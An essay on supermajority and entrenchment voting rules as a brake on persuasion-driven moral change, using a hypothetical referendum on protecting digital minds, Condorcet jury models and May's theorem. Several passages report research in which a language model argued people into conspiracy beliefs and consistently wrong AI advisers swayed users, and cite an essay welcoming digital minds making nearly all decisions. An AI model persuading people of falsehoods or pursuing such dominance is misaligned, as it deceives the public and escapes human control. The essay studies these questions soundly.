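# Supermajority and entrenchment rules as a brake on moral change driven by persuasion

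## What these rules are and why persuasion raises the question

Under a supermajority rule, a proposal passes only if it wins a stated share of the votes above one half, such as 60% or two thirds. Otherwise, the existing norm or law stays in force. Clubs, company boards, legislatures and above all constitutions use such rules, as the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg describes in *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of them. The rules began as a way to loosen the requirement of unanimity, when medieval cardinals needed a way to elect a pope even if they could not all agree. But in the past two centuries, people have mostly defended them as a restraint on majorities.

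One argument for that restraint concerns moral change. A new moral norm can win a majority because it is right or because its advocates argue well, and AI systems now produce skilled arguments at very little cost. This raises the question of whether a society should require more than a bare majority before it writes such a norm into law.

Suppose a country holds a referendum on legal protection for digital minds, AI programs that may have experiences of their own. The law would forbid their owners to delete them or make them suffer. An AI system wrote most of the campaign's arguments, and most voters who study them, including many who dislike the conclusion, cannot find a flaw. The proposal wins 54% of the vote, so it passes under simple majority rule, which requires more than half of the votes cast, but fails under a 60% rule. Nobody can tell from the count whether the 54% were persuaded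 because the arguments were correct or only because they were well written.

Voters have already faced a version of this without the AI. In November 2002, Floridians added a ban to their state constitution on confining or tethering pregnant pigs so that they cannot turn around. The vote was 2,611,011 to 2,157,047, or 54.8% in favour, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's report, *Voters in Florida, Oklahoma, Arkansas cast ballots on animal welfare issues* (2002). The ban became the favourite example of people who thought the constitution too easy to amend, and in 2006 Florida's voters raised the threshold for amendments to 60%. That change passed with 58% of the vote, less than the new rule requires, as the news site Axios recounts in *Why Florida requires 60% approval for constitutional amendments* (2024). Under a 60% threshold, the 2002 ban would have fallen about 250,000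 votes short. The state Chamber of Commerce called it outrageous that the constitution contained such a clause. The novelist and columnist Carl Hiaasen answered that the promoters of the higher threshold wanted to stop grassroots movements that threatened their hold on the state.

A supermajority rule changes the outcome only when support falls between a simple majority and the required supermajority. In February 2022, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt voted on giving non-human primates a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity. The official result was 12,895 in favour and 38,150 against (*Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022*, 2022). With 25% support, the proposal would have failed under any of the usual rules.

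### The rules in a body of 100 voters

Suppose all 100 voters vote, and a tie leaves the status quo in place. The blocking minority is the smallest group whose votes are enough to stop a proposal.

| Rule | Yes votes to pass | Blocking minority | Proposal with 54 Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | passes |
| 60% | 60 | 41 | fails |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 | fails |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | fails |

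Under simple majority rule, half the voters can block a change. The higher the threshold, the fewer voters it takes to block one. Under unanimity, a single voter in a group of 100 can keep the old norm in force against the other 99.

Every rule in the table with a threshold above one half favours the status quo. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule notes in *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005) that symmetric supermajority rules also exist. Under a symmetric 60% rule, neither side wins with less than 60%, so a 54–46 vote is a deadlock that people must break in some other way. The proposals for guarding moral norms concern asymmetric rules, under which the 46 No votes would win.

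A threshold also needs a base, the total from which the percentage is calculated, and the choice of base can matter more than the choice of percentage. In one of Vermeule's examples, 40 members of a 100-member body vote Yes, 20 vote No and 40 abstain. The measure passes under simple majority rule and even under a two-thirds rule, because 40 is two thirds of the 60 votes cast. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the measure fails because it needs 51 votes. Abstaining then has the same effect as voting No, so members can help defeat the measure without openly opposing it.

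Entrenchment, a separate matter, means making a norm harder to repeal than ordinary law, or impossible to repeal lawfully. It can come about almost by accident, as it did in Florida. Voters there added the pig clause with 54.8%, but removing it would also require a constitutional amendment, and since 2006 amendments have needed 60%. So 41% of voters can now keep the clause in force, although the 45% who opposed it could not block its adoption. The 60% rule is itself entrenched, because repealing it would also take 60%. Whoever designs such a system therefore has to set two thresholds, one for enacting a norm and one for repealing it, and they need not be equal.

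### Arguments that people cannot refute

The case for discounting the campaign in the referendum starts from a familiar experience, which the blogger Scott Alexander named in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for people or animals that stop trying after learning that their efforts change nothing. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found the books obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to those, and so on for several more rounds. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, several of whom were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had seemed practically proven to him were false. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless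 in this field, and he went back to believing the professors.

In the version that he reposted in 2019, Alexander defends this as correct reasoning about probability. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. The odds on a claim after someone hears an argument for it equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

P(argument convinces, if the claim is true) ÷ P(argument convinces, if the claim is false)

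Suppose a voter gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that digital minds deserve protection. If arguments for true claims convince this voter 90% of the time and arguments for false claims 30% of the time, a convincing argument should triple the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If arguments for false claims convince just as often as arguments for true ones, the voter should stay at 20%, however good the argument seems. When the rates are closer but not equal, the voter should move less. At 90% and 75%, for example, the voter should go to 23%. Ignoring a convincing argument altogether is therefore right only when the rates are equal, though it may be nearly right in many other cases.

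The philosopher Jeremy Fantl develops the same thought more carefully in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He argues that a person can know an argument is misleading even after studying it, finding every step compelling and failing to find the flaw. Everyone accepts this for trick proofs that 1 equals 0, and Fantl extends it to ethics and politics. He holds that a lack of expertise can even help, because someone untrained in statistics should expect misleading statistical arguments to look flawless, so looking flawless is weak evidence that such an argument is right. Nathan Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More* (2024), questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to dismiss an argument and keep one's knowledge. Fantl also sets a condition that matters in the referendum, which is that the belief under attack must rest on something the person can judge well. Most people's belief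 that torture is wrong meets this condition, but it is doubtful that many people have any view about the moral status of software that does.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that AI makes the problem general, because once highly persuasive but not reliably truthful AI-written arguments are common, people lose some of their warrant for any belief they formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which means having a reason to stop trusting one's evidence without gaining any evidence for the other side. It applies equally to people who came to believe through argument that the existing norm is right.

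The best direct evidence on how close the ratio is to 1 in practice concerns factual beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first of three experiments, the model raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it, a statistical tie. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.8 points and lowered it by 11.2, so truth regained an advantage. The ratio therefore depends partly on how people build and instruct the systems.

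Whether people follow good advisers rather than bad ones also depends on feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers that were always right with advisers that were always wrong, using questions from physics, probability and logic. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the bad adviser persuaded participants 48% of the time and the good one 38%. Voters in the referendum don't get to check their moral judgments against a correct answer, so their situation is closer to the second condition.

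Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, while patently absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. People apparently discount the worst arguments but do not distinguish much among the rest. This finding does not show how far such advice shifts moral opinion across a population.

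### From one person to a public

A person who follows Alexander's policy keeps a belief until they have something stronger than an argument that feels convincing. A high voting bar would have roughly the same effect on a public, which would keep its law until more than a slim majority was convinced.

Alexander's policy differs from a supermajority rule in several ways, some of them important. He limits it to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and says that he trusts his own reason in most other cases. A 60% rule applies to every proposal put under it, whether the argument for it is a subtle piece of AI-written philosophy or a photograph of a pig that cannot turn around. Alexander can also fall back on the standard chronology of the ancient Near East, which archaeologists have checked against evidence. A society that rejects a moral proposal falls back on whatever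 law it already had, which perhaps no one ever examined carefully.

Someone who wrongly ignores Velikovsky or his critics mostly harms himself, but when an electorate wrongly ignores an argument about pigs or digital minds, the harm falls on beings who can't vote. Persuasion can also serve either side of a vote. Under a 60% rule, a campaign to keep the old norm needs only 41 voters in 100, so a skilled writer with a bad argument may find it easier to defend the norm than to change it. Alexander's private policy doesn't create this imbalance, because ignoring clever arguments protects him from them whichever side they support.

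Despite his own policy, he is glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and make others willing to consider it. A supermajority rule leaves such people free to speak but raises the number of citizens they must win over before the law changes.

### Norms in law and norms in custom

A parliament or an electorate can adopt a moral norm by enacting it on a known date, with penalties for breaking it. People can also adopt a norm by gradually coming to believe it and live by it, which happens on no particular date and without a count. Voting rules govern only enactment. Whatever the threshold, someone whom a chatbot has convinced that deleting a digital companion is wrong can refuse to do it, shun friends who do, and bring up children to think the same. Similarly, the 12,895 people in Basel-Stadt who voted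 for primate rights could keep their view after they lost.

Customary change may well be the larger force. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, expects human values to drift dramatically over long periods unless someone locks them in, and notes that each generation takes over society from the last without anyone deciding that it should. A high bar can therefore delay the legal effects of persuasion-driven change, which succeeds through the skill or volume of argument, whether or not the argument is sound. If the persuasion continues and custom shifts far enough, the 60% of voters needed to pass the law will eventually support it.

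Enactment does not always go through a popular vote either. In May 2008 the California Supreme Court held that the state constitution permitted same-sex marriage. That November, as Schwartzberg relates, voters overturned the ruling with Proposition 8, an amendment that won 52.3% of the vote. A high bar helps whichever side already has its position in law, so a 60% bar on amendments would have preserved the new right.

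### Two ways to be wrong

Mistaken adoption means adopting a new moral norm that is worse than the one it replaces. Mistaken rejection means keeping an existing norm when the proposed one is better. With 100 voters, raising the bar from 51 votes to 60 blocks every proposal that would have received 51 to 59. Some of those would have been mistaken adoptions, which the higher bar prevents. The others would have been improvements, so blocking them is mistaken rejection.

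Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how many of the stopped proposals are bad and on how much each mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of them that are worse than the status quo, *A* the average harm of a mistaken adoption and *R* the average harm of a mistaken rejection. The higher bar does more good than harm if

*qA* > (1 − *q*)*R*.

If adopting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, a supermajority rule does more good than harm only if more than half of the proposals it stops are bad. If rejecting a good one is three times as harmful, more than three quarters must be bad. How often narrowly winning proposals are bad depends on the quality of the existing norms as well as the quality of the arguments, so the fact that clever arguments sometimes win is not enough to justify the rule.

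Digital minds could make both harms enormous. Bentham's Bulldog fears mistaken rejection most, arguing that nearly all past societies committed grave moral wrongs they failed to recognise and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Most of the sentient beings who ever live may also be digital, on this view, which would raise the stakes. The same essay favours basic political rights for AIs and expects that digital minds would then become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. The author welcomes that prospect, but if the underlying argument is wrong, this would be a mistaken adoption that no later human majority could reverse.

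There are three views on what to do with the 54%. On the high-bar view, the proposal should fail, because supporters of a new moral norm should have to persuade a clear supermajority before it binds everyone. Defenders of simple majority rule would let it pass, since any higher bar gives a No vote more weight than a Yes vote, and the mathematician Kenneth May proved that only majority rule meets certain basic conditions of fairness. The slowed-majority view keeps the threshold at one half but requires the proposal to win more than once, with time between votes for opponents to find any flaws.

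## The case for requiring more than a simple majority

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave two rules for deciding how large a majority a proposal should need. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he says that the graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity. But the more urgent the question, the smaller the winning side's lead may be, and a single vote is enough when the decision can't wait. In a later work on the government of Poland, which the political theorist Christian List quotes in *What is special about the proportion?* (2003), Rousseau suggested, only as an illustration, three quarters for legislation, two thirds for matters of state and a bare lead for elections.

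Rousseau thought that citizens voting on a law are judging whether it fits the general will, the common interest they share as members of the state. Those who lose the vote learn that they were mistaken. In his view, near-unanimity suggests that the public has found its common interest, and long quarrels suggest that factions are pursuing their own. But he also thought unanimity proves nothing when fear and flattery produce it. His example was the Roman senators under the emperor Otho, who cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that Vitellius would not know what each of them had said if he came to power.

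Rousseau's two rules conflict in the referendum on digital minds. The question is grave, which calls for a high voting threshold, but if the programs are suffering now, it is also urgent, which calls for a low one. Rousseau recommends combining the rules but does not say how.

### Weighing two kinds of cost

In chapter 6 of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe a method for choosing a voting rule. They imagine a person who weighs two costs without knowing which side they will be on in later votes.

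External costs are the harms this person expects from decisions that others make against their interests. These are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, when the person can veto anything. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the number who must agree, and they rise steeply near unanimity, because every holdout can then demand a price for consenting. If *t* is the number who must agree, the best rule is the *t* that minimises

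external costs(*t*) + decision costs(*t*).

Nothing about this sum of costs makes one half a special threshold. Buchanan and Tullock remark that 51% seems little better than 49%, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks one of the cost curves bends sharply at the midpoint.

The best threshold also varies with the subject. For schooling, policing or fire safety, a moderate threshold is enough because doing nothing is harmful and a bad decision is bearable. A law that changes established rights can hurt someone far more, so Buchanan and Tullock expect a rational person to insist on near-unanimity and otherwise accept the harms of leaving the matter to private decisions. Their example is zoning, where changing the permitted use of one plot may require the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. A law against deleting digital minds would take away a right that owners of AI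 programs now have, so on this account it would need a high threshold.

The argument is weaker for laws that bind everyone alike, because they give a majority less opportunity to impose costs on others. It also assumes that nobody can predict which side they will usually be on. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, lasting divisions in which one coalition dominates from the start. Pigs and digital minds are worse off than any such minority because they have no vote. Requiring unanimity among humans protects each human from the others, but it doesn't protect a sow in a crate. If the person choosing the rule also counted harms to those without a vote, external costs would not fall to zero as the threshold rose. They could even increase, because a higher threshold makes it harder to outlaw the practice that causes the harm.

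### Correcting for predictable mistakes

In *A pragmatic defense of originalism*, the legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport base their argument on the mistakes that majorities tend to make. They argue that a simple majority is usually good enough for ordinary laws but not for entrenched ones.

Requiring a supermajority to entrench a norm can help prevent three problems. First, a narrow majority may entrench a norm that a large minority hates. The losers then have little hope of undoing it, and they may turn against the constitution itself. Second, a party may entrench a policy that it doesn't think worth entrenching, just to stop its rivals from entrenching the opposite later. A supermajority rule makes this harder because neither party can usually meet it alone. Third, people tend to assume that current trends will continue, so a majority may write a temporary enthusiasm into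 permanent law.

Elsewhere the two scholars extend the argument to some ordinary laws. Their encyclopedia entry *Supermajority Rules* describes a supermajority rule as a filter that can block more bad legislation than good where special interests distort majority decisions. Their main example is public spending, because the groups that gain from a spending law lobby for it and few lobby against it. In *More on Supermajority Rules*, a post for the website Law & Liberty, Rappaport compares such a rule to the precautions of people who know that they overeat and make it harder for themselves to get food. Because they err mostly in one direction, it would be unwise for them to treat "eat" and "don't eat" alike.

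This argument is good wherever errors run mostly one way. It covers persuasion-driven change only if skilled campaigns favour new moral norms more than old ones. That is not obvious, because a company that owns a million digital minds has more money at stake than the people who want to protect them. Rappaport is much less confident about regulation than about spending. In another post, *James Buchanan and Supermajority Rules*, he worries that special interests may defend bad regulations already in force, and suggests a high bar for adding regulations but not for removing them.

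The argument from entrenchment also does not cover many moral laws. It applies to Florida's pig clause, but it gives no reason to require a supermajority for a statute protecting digital minds, because the next majority could repeal that statute. McGinnis and Rappaport also require that the right people take part in the vote. They count the exclusion of African Americans and women as a defect in how the United States adopted its Constitution.

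### A presumption against coercion

In *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues for a high bar to passing laws, on the premise that coercing people always needs a justification that every reasonable citizen has grounds to accept, while leaving them alone needs none. He considers it worse for a legislature to pass a law that lacks such a justification than to fail to pass one that has it. He expects some reformers to press for unjustified laws and some conservatives to resist justified ones, and he wants procedures that guard mainly against the reformers. In his view, someone whose bill fails under such procedures has not been unfairly slighted, because she was asking to limit other people's liberty and bore the burden of proof.

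In his reply, *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, the political scientist Steffen Ganghof (2012) grants Gaus's moral premise for the sake of argument but denies that it justifies a bias against new laws. He argues that legislators do not coerce anyone by voting. Officials do so by enforcing a law, for as long as they enforce it, so an old law needs justifying as much as a new one. A supermajority rule would, for example, make it harder for a parliament to cut a tax rate from 80% to 20%, even if everyone agreed that the cut would reduce coercion. A rule that followed from Gaus's premise would let a minority of, say, 35% strike down old coercive laws as well as block new ones. Ganghof doubts that such a system would be stable and does not propose it.

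Gaus also accepts that people who harm others have to justify what they do. Ganghof points out that this can reverse the burden of proof, since a legislature that fails to act may then leave an unjustified harm in place. The legislature could hold two votes, with a high threshold for finding that a practice does harm and, if that is met, a bias towards regulating it. But legislators who opposed regulation would have a strong incentive to deny the harm in the first vote.

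A presumption against coercion can't determine who bears the burden of proof for the digital-minds law until people have settled whether the programs can suffer, which is the question that divides them. If the programs can suffer, their owners are harming them and owe a justification. Otherwise, the law coerces the owners to no purpose.

Ganghof's reply succeeds against a high bar for all new laws, but not against a narrower rule that sets a high bar for laws that add coercion and a lower one for laws that remove it. Rappaport suggests something similar for regulation. In his later book *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus still rejects strict neutrality between passing and not passing laws, but he concedes that something closer to majority rule may be better for a deeply unjust society, which is how supporters of a new moral norm often see their own.

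### Votes as evidence

The epistemic argument treats each vote as evidence about which option is better. It assumes that one option really is better, as do the terms "mistaken adoption" and "mistaken rejection". The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet developed the basic model in the eighteenth century, and *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) generalizes it.

Suppose that each voter judges correctly with probability *p*, which is above one half and is the same whether the proposal is good or bad. Suppose also that voters judge independently. Each Yes vote then multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each No vote divides them by the same number. A Yes and a No cancel out, which leaves only the margin *m*, the number of Yes votes minus the number of No votes:

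odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ

Adopting the proposal does less expected harm than rejecting it when the odds that it is right, given the vote, exceed *A*/*R*, where *A* is the harm of adopting it mistakenly and *R* is the harm of rejecting it mistakenly. If the odds are even before the vote and the two mistakes are equally harmful, any majority is enough to justify adoption, so simple majority rule is best.

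A high voting threshold needs some asymmetry between adopting and rejecting a proposal to justify it. Suppose that each voter is right 60% of the time, that the proposal has a 10% chance of being right before the vote, and that a mistaken adoption is three times as bad as a mistaken rejection. The odds that the proposal is right start at 1 to 9 and must exceed 3 to 1 to justify adoption, so the vote must multiply them by more than 27. Each net Yes vote multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6 and 1.5⁹ is about 38.4, the proposal needs a margin of 9 votes, which is 55 to 46 in a body of 101. Whether an existing norm deserves the favourable starting point assumed here is a separate question.

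The gain over simple majority rule can be large in a body of this size. If 100 of 1,000 such proposals are good and 900 are bad, simple majority rule would adopt about 19 bad ones and reject about 2 good ones. Requiring 55 votes would cut the bad adoptions to about 2 but reject about 11 good proposals. A 60% rule, which requires 61 votes, would stop almost all the bad proposals but reject about 49 good ones. If each mistaken adoption counts as three units of harm and each mistaken rejection as one, the total harm is about 59 under simple majority rule, 17 under the 55-vote rule and 49 under the 60% rule.

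Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best voting threshold from the initial bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the body. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, report a later result by Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan that some threshold rule is always best when voters are equally able. When voters differ in ability, the best rule gives more weight to the better judges. So anyone who defends a high threshold purely as a way to find the truth also has a reason to give experts extra votes, and needs some other principle to reject that.

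Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also show that a badly chosen threshold can change how people vote. They assume that all voters want the same thing and differ only in their judgment of the facts. With 100 such voters under a 60% rule and the numbers from the example, one person's vote matters only if exactly 59 of the others vote Yes and 40 vote No. In that case, a doubter who counts their own doubts as another No should still put the odds at about 164 to 1 in favour of the proposal, and so should vote Yes against their own judgment. If many people reason this way, a proposal can get 60 Yes votes without 60 people finding it convincing.

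### A margin or a percentage

The formula contains the margin but not the size of the electorate. The same lead of 9 votes therefore corresponds to very different percentages:

| Voters | Votes needed in the example | Share | Yes votes under a 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 to 0 | 100% | 6 |
| 45 | 27 to 18 | 60% | 27 |
| 101 | 55 to 46 | 54.5% | 61 |
| 1,001 | 505 to 496 | 50.4% | 601 |
| 1,000,001 | 500,005 to 499,996 | 50.0004% | 600,001 |

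On these assumptions, a 60% rule suits a committee of 45 but is too lax for a committee of nine and far too strict for a country. Even if each voter were right only 51% of the time, the required margin would rise to about 83 votes, still a tiny fraction of a million votes.

List compares two hypothetical juries. In one, all 12 jurors vote to convict. In the other, 507 vote to convict and 493 to acquit. If the jurors are equally competent and independent, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. In the German Bundestag, the margin needed for a two-thirds majority of all members rose from 134 in 1949, when it had 402 members, to 224 in 1994, when it had 672. Unless the members had become worse judges, the rule required more evidence in 1994 for the same kind of decision.

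In a large electorate, a fixed supermajority requirement can also cause more mistakes than it prevents. If voters are right 55% of the time, a good proposal will win about 55% of a million votes and a bad one about 45%. Simple majority rule almost always gets both right, so a 60% rule prevents almost no mistakes and almost always rejects the good proposal. Fey (2001), in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, proves more generally that as the electorate grows, the chance that the right option wins the required share approaches certainty if average competence is above that share, and zero if it is below. In a smaller body, even competence slightly above the required share may not help much. With 100 voters who are each right 67.3% of the time, the right option reaches two thirds in only 57.5% of cases.

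A model that assumes voters judge independently doesn't justify trusting tiny margins in real electorates. Florida's pig clause won by 453,964 votes. If each voter had been right 50.1% of the time, the model would multiply the odds in the clause's favour by a number 789 digits long. No referendum can justify that much confidence. The likeliest fault is the assumption of independence, since one advertisement or AI system can sway many voters at once. The model's failure removes an argument for trusting small margins, but it doesn't by itself justify a 60% threshold.

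### When the percentage matters again

In his 2003 research report, List asks what would make the percentage the right measure. He keeps the rest of Condorcet's model and lets each voter's competence depend on the number of voters, *n*. The percentage alone then determines how far a vote should shift the odds if, and only if, competence follows the formula

*p*(*n*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*/*n*)),

where *k* is a positive constant. In the running example, a 60% rule would be right at every size if *k* were about 16.5. Each of 101 voters would then be right 54% of the time, and each of a million voters 50.0004% of the time.

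List's result requires competence to fall at exactly this rate, and he offers no evidence that it does. It is plausible that competence falls to some extent, because one voter among millions has little influence on the outcome and little reason to spend a weekend checking arguments about machine consciousness. Condorcet himself thought very large assemblies would contain more ignorance and prejudice.

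At this rate, competence falls too fast for adding voters to make the group reliable. With a million voters, simple majority rule would pick the better option only about 50.3% of the time. A 60% majority would be good evidence for a proposal, but even a good proposal would have practically no chance of winning one.

The defender has a more promising argument if we drop the assumption that voters are equally good at recognising good and bad proposals. List shows that the margin alone is then not enough to judge a proposal, because a Yes and a No no longer cancel out. Suppose that each voter has a 74% chance of supporting a good proposal and a 45% chance of supporting a bad one. A Yes multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by about 1.64, while a No divides them by about 2.12. A No is stronger evidence because these voters are more likely to support a bad proposal (45%) than to reject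 a good one (26%). In the running example, the proposal would now need 64 of 101 votes, and the required share would settle near 60% as the electorate grew.

Even so, a 60% rule would make little difference in a large electorate of this kind, because bad proposals would win about 45% of the vote and fail under simple majority rule anyway. The higher threshold helps only if bad proposals often win between 50% and 60% while good ones usually win more than 60%. If bad proposals typically won 55% and good ones 65%, a 60% rule would block nearly all the bad ones and pass nearly all the good ones, while simple majority rule would pass both. If both typically won 55%, the 60% rule would block both. Anyone who defends the rule as a filter for truth therefore has to show that good proposals usually win more support than bad ones, and that the threshold falls between the two levels of support.

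A defender of supermajority rules can also argue for them without claiming that they help voters reach the truth. List notes that requiring a fixed percentage may still be justified because it protects minorities by giving any sufficiently large group a veto. In his 2004 paper he adds that broad endorsement may make a decision more legitimate. Neither reason depends on the size of the electorate or the competence of its members, but a defender who relies on either must still explain why No voters should have more power than Yes voters.

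## The majoritarian case: May's theorem and equal votes

When a group must choose between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies four simple conditions. Kenneth May proved this in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), and critics of supermajority rules often start from his theorem. In May's model, each voter supports one option, supports the other or is indifferent, which amounts to abstaining. The result is a win for one option or a tie. These are the conditions:

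- Decisiveness: every possible pattern of votes leads to exactly one result, and a tie counts as a result.
- Anonymity: only the number of votes counts, not who cast them.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

A rule meets all four if and only if the option with more votes always wins and equal numbers always produce a tie.

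### The proof with 100 voters

It is easy to check that simple majority rule meets the conditions. The harder part is to show that no other rule does. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the proof in steps, which go like this for 100 voters:

1. By anonymity, the rule must go by the counts alone. If 50 people vote Yes and 50 vote No, it makes no difference which 50.
2. Suppose that Yes won at 50 to 50. If all the voters switched sides, neutrality would require No to win. But the count would still be 50 to 50, so by anonymity Yes would have to win again. Both can't happen, so Yes doesn't win at 50 to 50. The same reasoning rules out a win for No, which leaves a tie.
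3. At 51 to 49, imagine that one of the Yes voters had voted No. The result would have been a tie. Moving that voter back to Yes breaks the tie, by positive responsiveness, so Yes wins. One more vote can't hurt Yes, so it also wins at 52 to 48 and with every larger lead.
4. By neutrality, No wins whenever it has the larger number.

Abstentions hardly change the argument. For a vote of 50 to 49 with one abstention, it starts from a tie of 49 to 49 with two abstentions.

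Hansen also shows that every condition in the theorem is necessary by giving, for each one, a rule that violates it but satisfies the rest. For example, counting one member's vote twice violates only anonymity, while requiring one of the options to get two thirds of the votes to win violates only neutrality.

A 60% rule breaks neutrality in the same way. If 59 of 100 voters want a change and 41 want to keep the status quo, the status quo wins. If they all switch sides, the status quo wins again, this time with 59 votes. The symmetric 60% rule, under which neither side wins without 60%, treats the options alike but breaks positive responsiveness, because at 54 to 46 one more Yes vote doesn't end the deadlock.

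Simple majority rule isn't perfectly neutral in practice either. Ties have to be settled, because a law is either in force or not. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) says that the British House of Commons settles them in favour of the status quo, which breaks neutrality. The US Senate uses a casting vote, which breaks anonymity. These departures are small. With 100 voters, settling ties for the status quo matters only when the vote is 50 to 50, whereas a 60% rule keeps the status quo at every count from 50 to 59 Yes votes.

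### From equal options to equal citizens

Neutrality is about options, but political equality is about people. A 60% rule takes no notice of who casts which vote, so it satisfies anonymity, the condition that May himself called "egalitarian". To show that the rule treats citizens unequally, a majoritarian needs a longer argument:

1. A community of equals should not use a voting rule that favours some citizens over others.
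2. A 60% rule favours the status quo.
3. A rule that favours an option favours the citizens who prefer that option.
4. So a community of equals should not use a 60% rule.

May's theorem shows that simple majority rule is the only decisive and responsive rule that favours no voter or option.

The political scientist Anthony McGann defends the step from treating options equally to treating people equally. The status quo suits some voters better than others, so a rule that protects it also protects the voters it suits. The rule can't protect every group in this way, because making a law harder to change also makes it harder for those who dislike the law to escape it. In the referendum on digital minds, a 60% rule would favour the programs' owners and anyone else who wants to leave the law alone.

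One reply is that everybody has the same right to join a blocking minority. In *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, his New Republic review of Schwartzberg's book, Vermeule grants that supermajority rule respects equality in a "bloodless sense". But people can usually tell in advance which group will benefit. He compares the reply to saying that rich and poor have an equal right to sleep under the bridges of Paris.

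How unequal the rule is in practice depends on whether the same people keep losing. Someone who supports about half of all proposals benefits from the high threshold on some votes and is hurt by it on others, while someone who supports nearly every moral reform is hurt repeatedly. Many people's moral views are probably correlated from one vote to the next, so the third premise is stronger for a rule about moral norms than for one about unrelated questions.

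The theorem also depends on a strict idea of equality among voters. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) show that a rule can break anonymity and still give every voter the same role. Suppose that nine voters live in three districts of three, and that a proposal passes if it wins a majority in two districts. Four Yes votes can defeat five No votes if two fall in one district and two in another. No voter has a privileged position, because the districts are all alike and so are the places within them. But the result depends on where the four supporters live, so the rule isn't anonymous.

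Bartholdi and colleagues find that in large populations such rules can let a tiny fraction of the voters win, though the winning group can never be smaller than the square root of the population, or 1,000 people in a million. Giving voters equal roles therefore doesn't require simple majority rule. This doesn't support the 60% rule, which breaks neutrality rather than anonymity, but a majoritarian must explain why the side with more votes should win, as well as why voters should be equal.

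### Equal respect for each citizen's judgment

Schwartzberg offers such an explanation. In her history, the counted vote began as an aristocratic practice. Members of an elite counted one another's votes because they believed they had superior judgment, while ordinary people could only shout their approval. Democratic Athens extended the counted vote to ordinary citizens, at least for some decisions. Counting people's votes one by one means accepting that each person's judgment is worth counting.

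Melissa Schwartzberg argues that a democracy should presume people's judgments to be of equal merit, whether they are judging their own interests or the common good. She calls this principle "equal epistemic respect" in an interview with Bullock and Long (2024), *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*. In her view, weighing people's judgments unequally is an affront to their dignity. Under a 60% rule, it takes 60 Yes votes to overcome 40 No votes, so each No vote weighs as much as one and a half Yes votes.

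One of Schwartzberg's examples is British Columbia's May 2005 referendum on a new electoral system. A citizens' assembly of 160 members, chosen by a near-random draw, had proposed the system after spending six weekends learning about electoral systems and another six deliberating. The proposal won in 77 of 79 districts and took 57.7% of the vote, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. On her view, its supporters have a complaint even if the new system was a bad idea, because the rule gave their judgments less weight than their opponents' judgments.

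A defender of the threshold can argue that it insults no one, since unequal weights are an insult only if there is no good reason for them. A patient may insist that two doctors both recommend an operation because she considers needless surgery worse than a delay, not because she thinks the more cautious doctor is wiser. Similarly, a society could respect all its voters equally and still want more than a slim majority before taking a particular risk.

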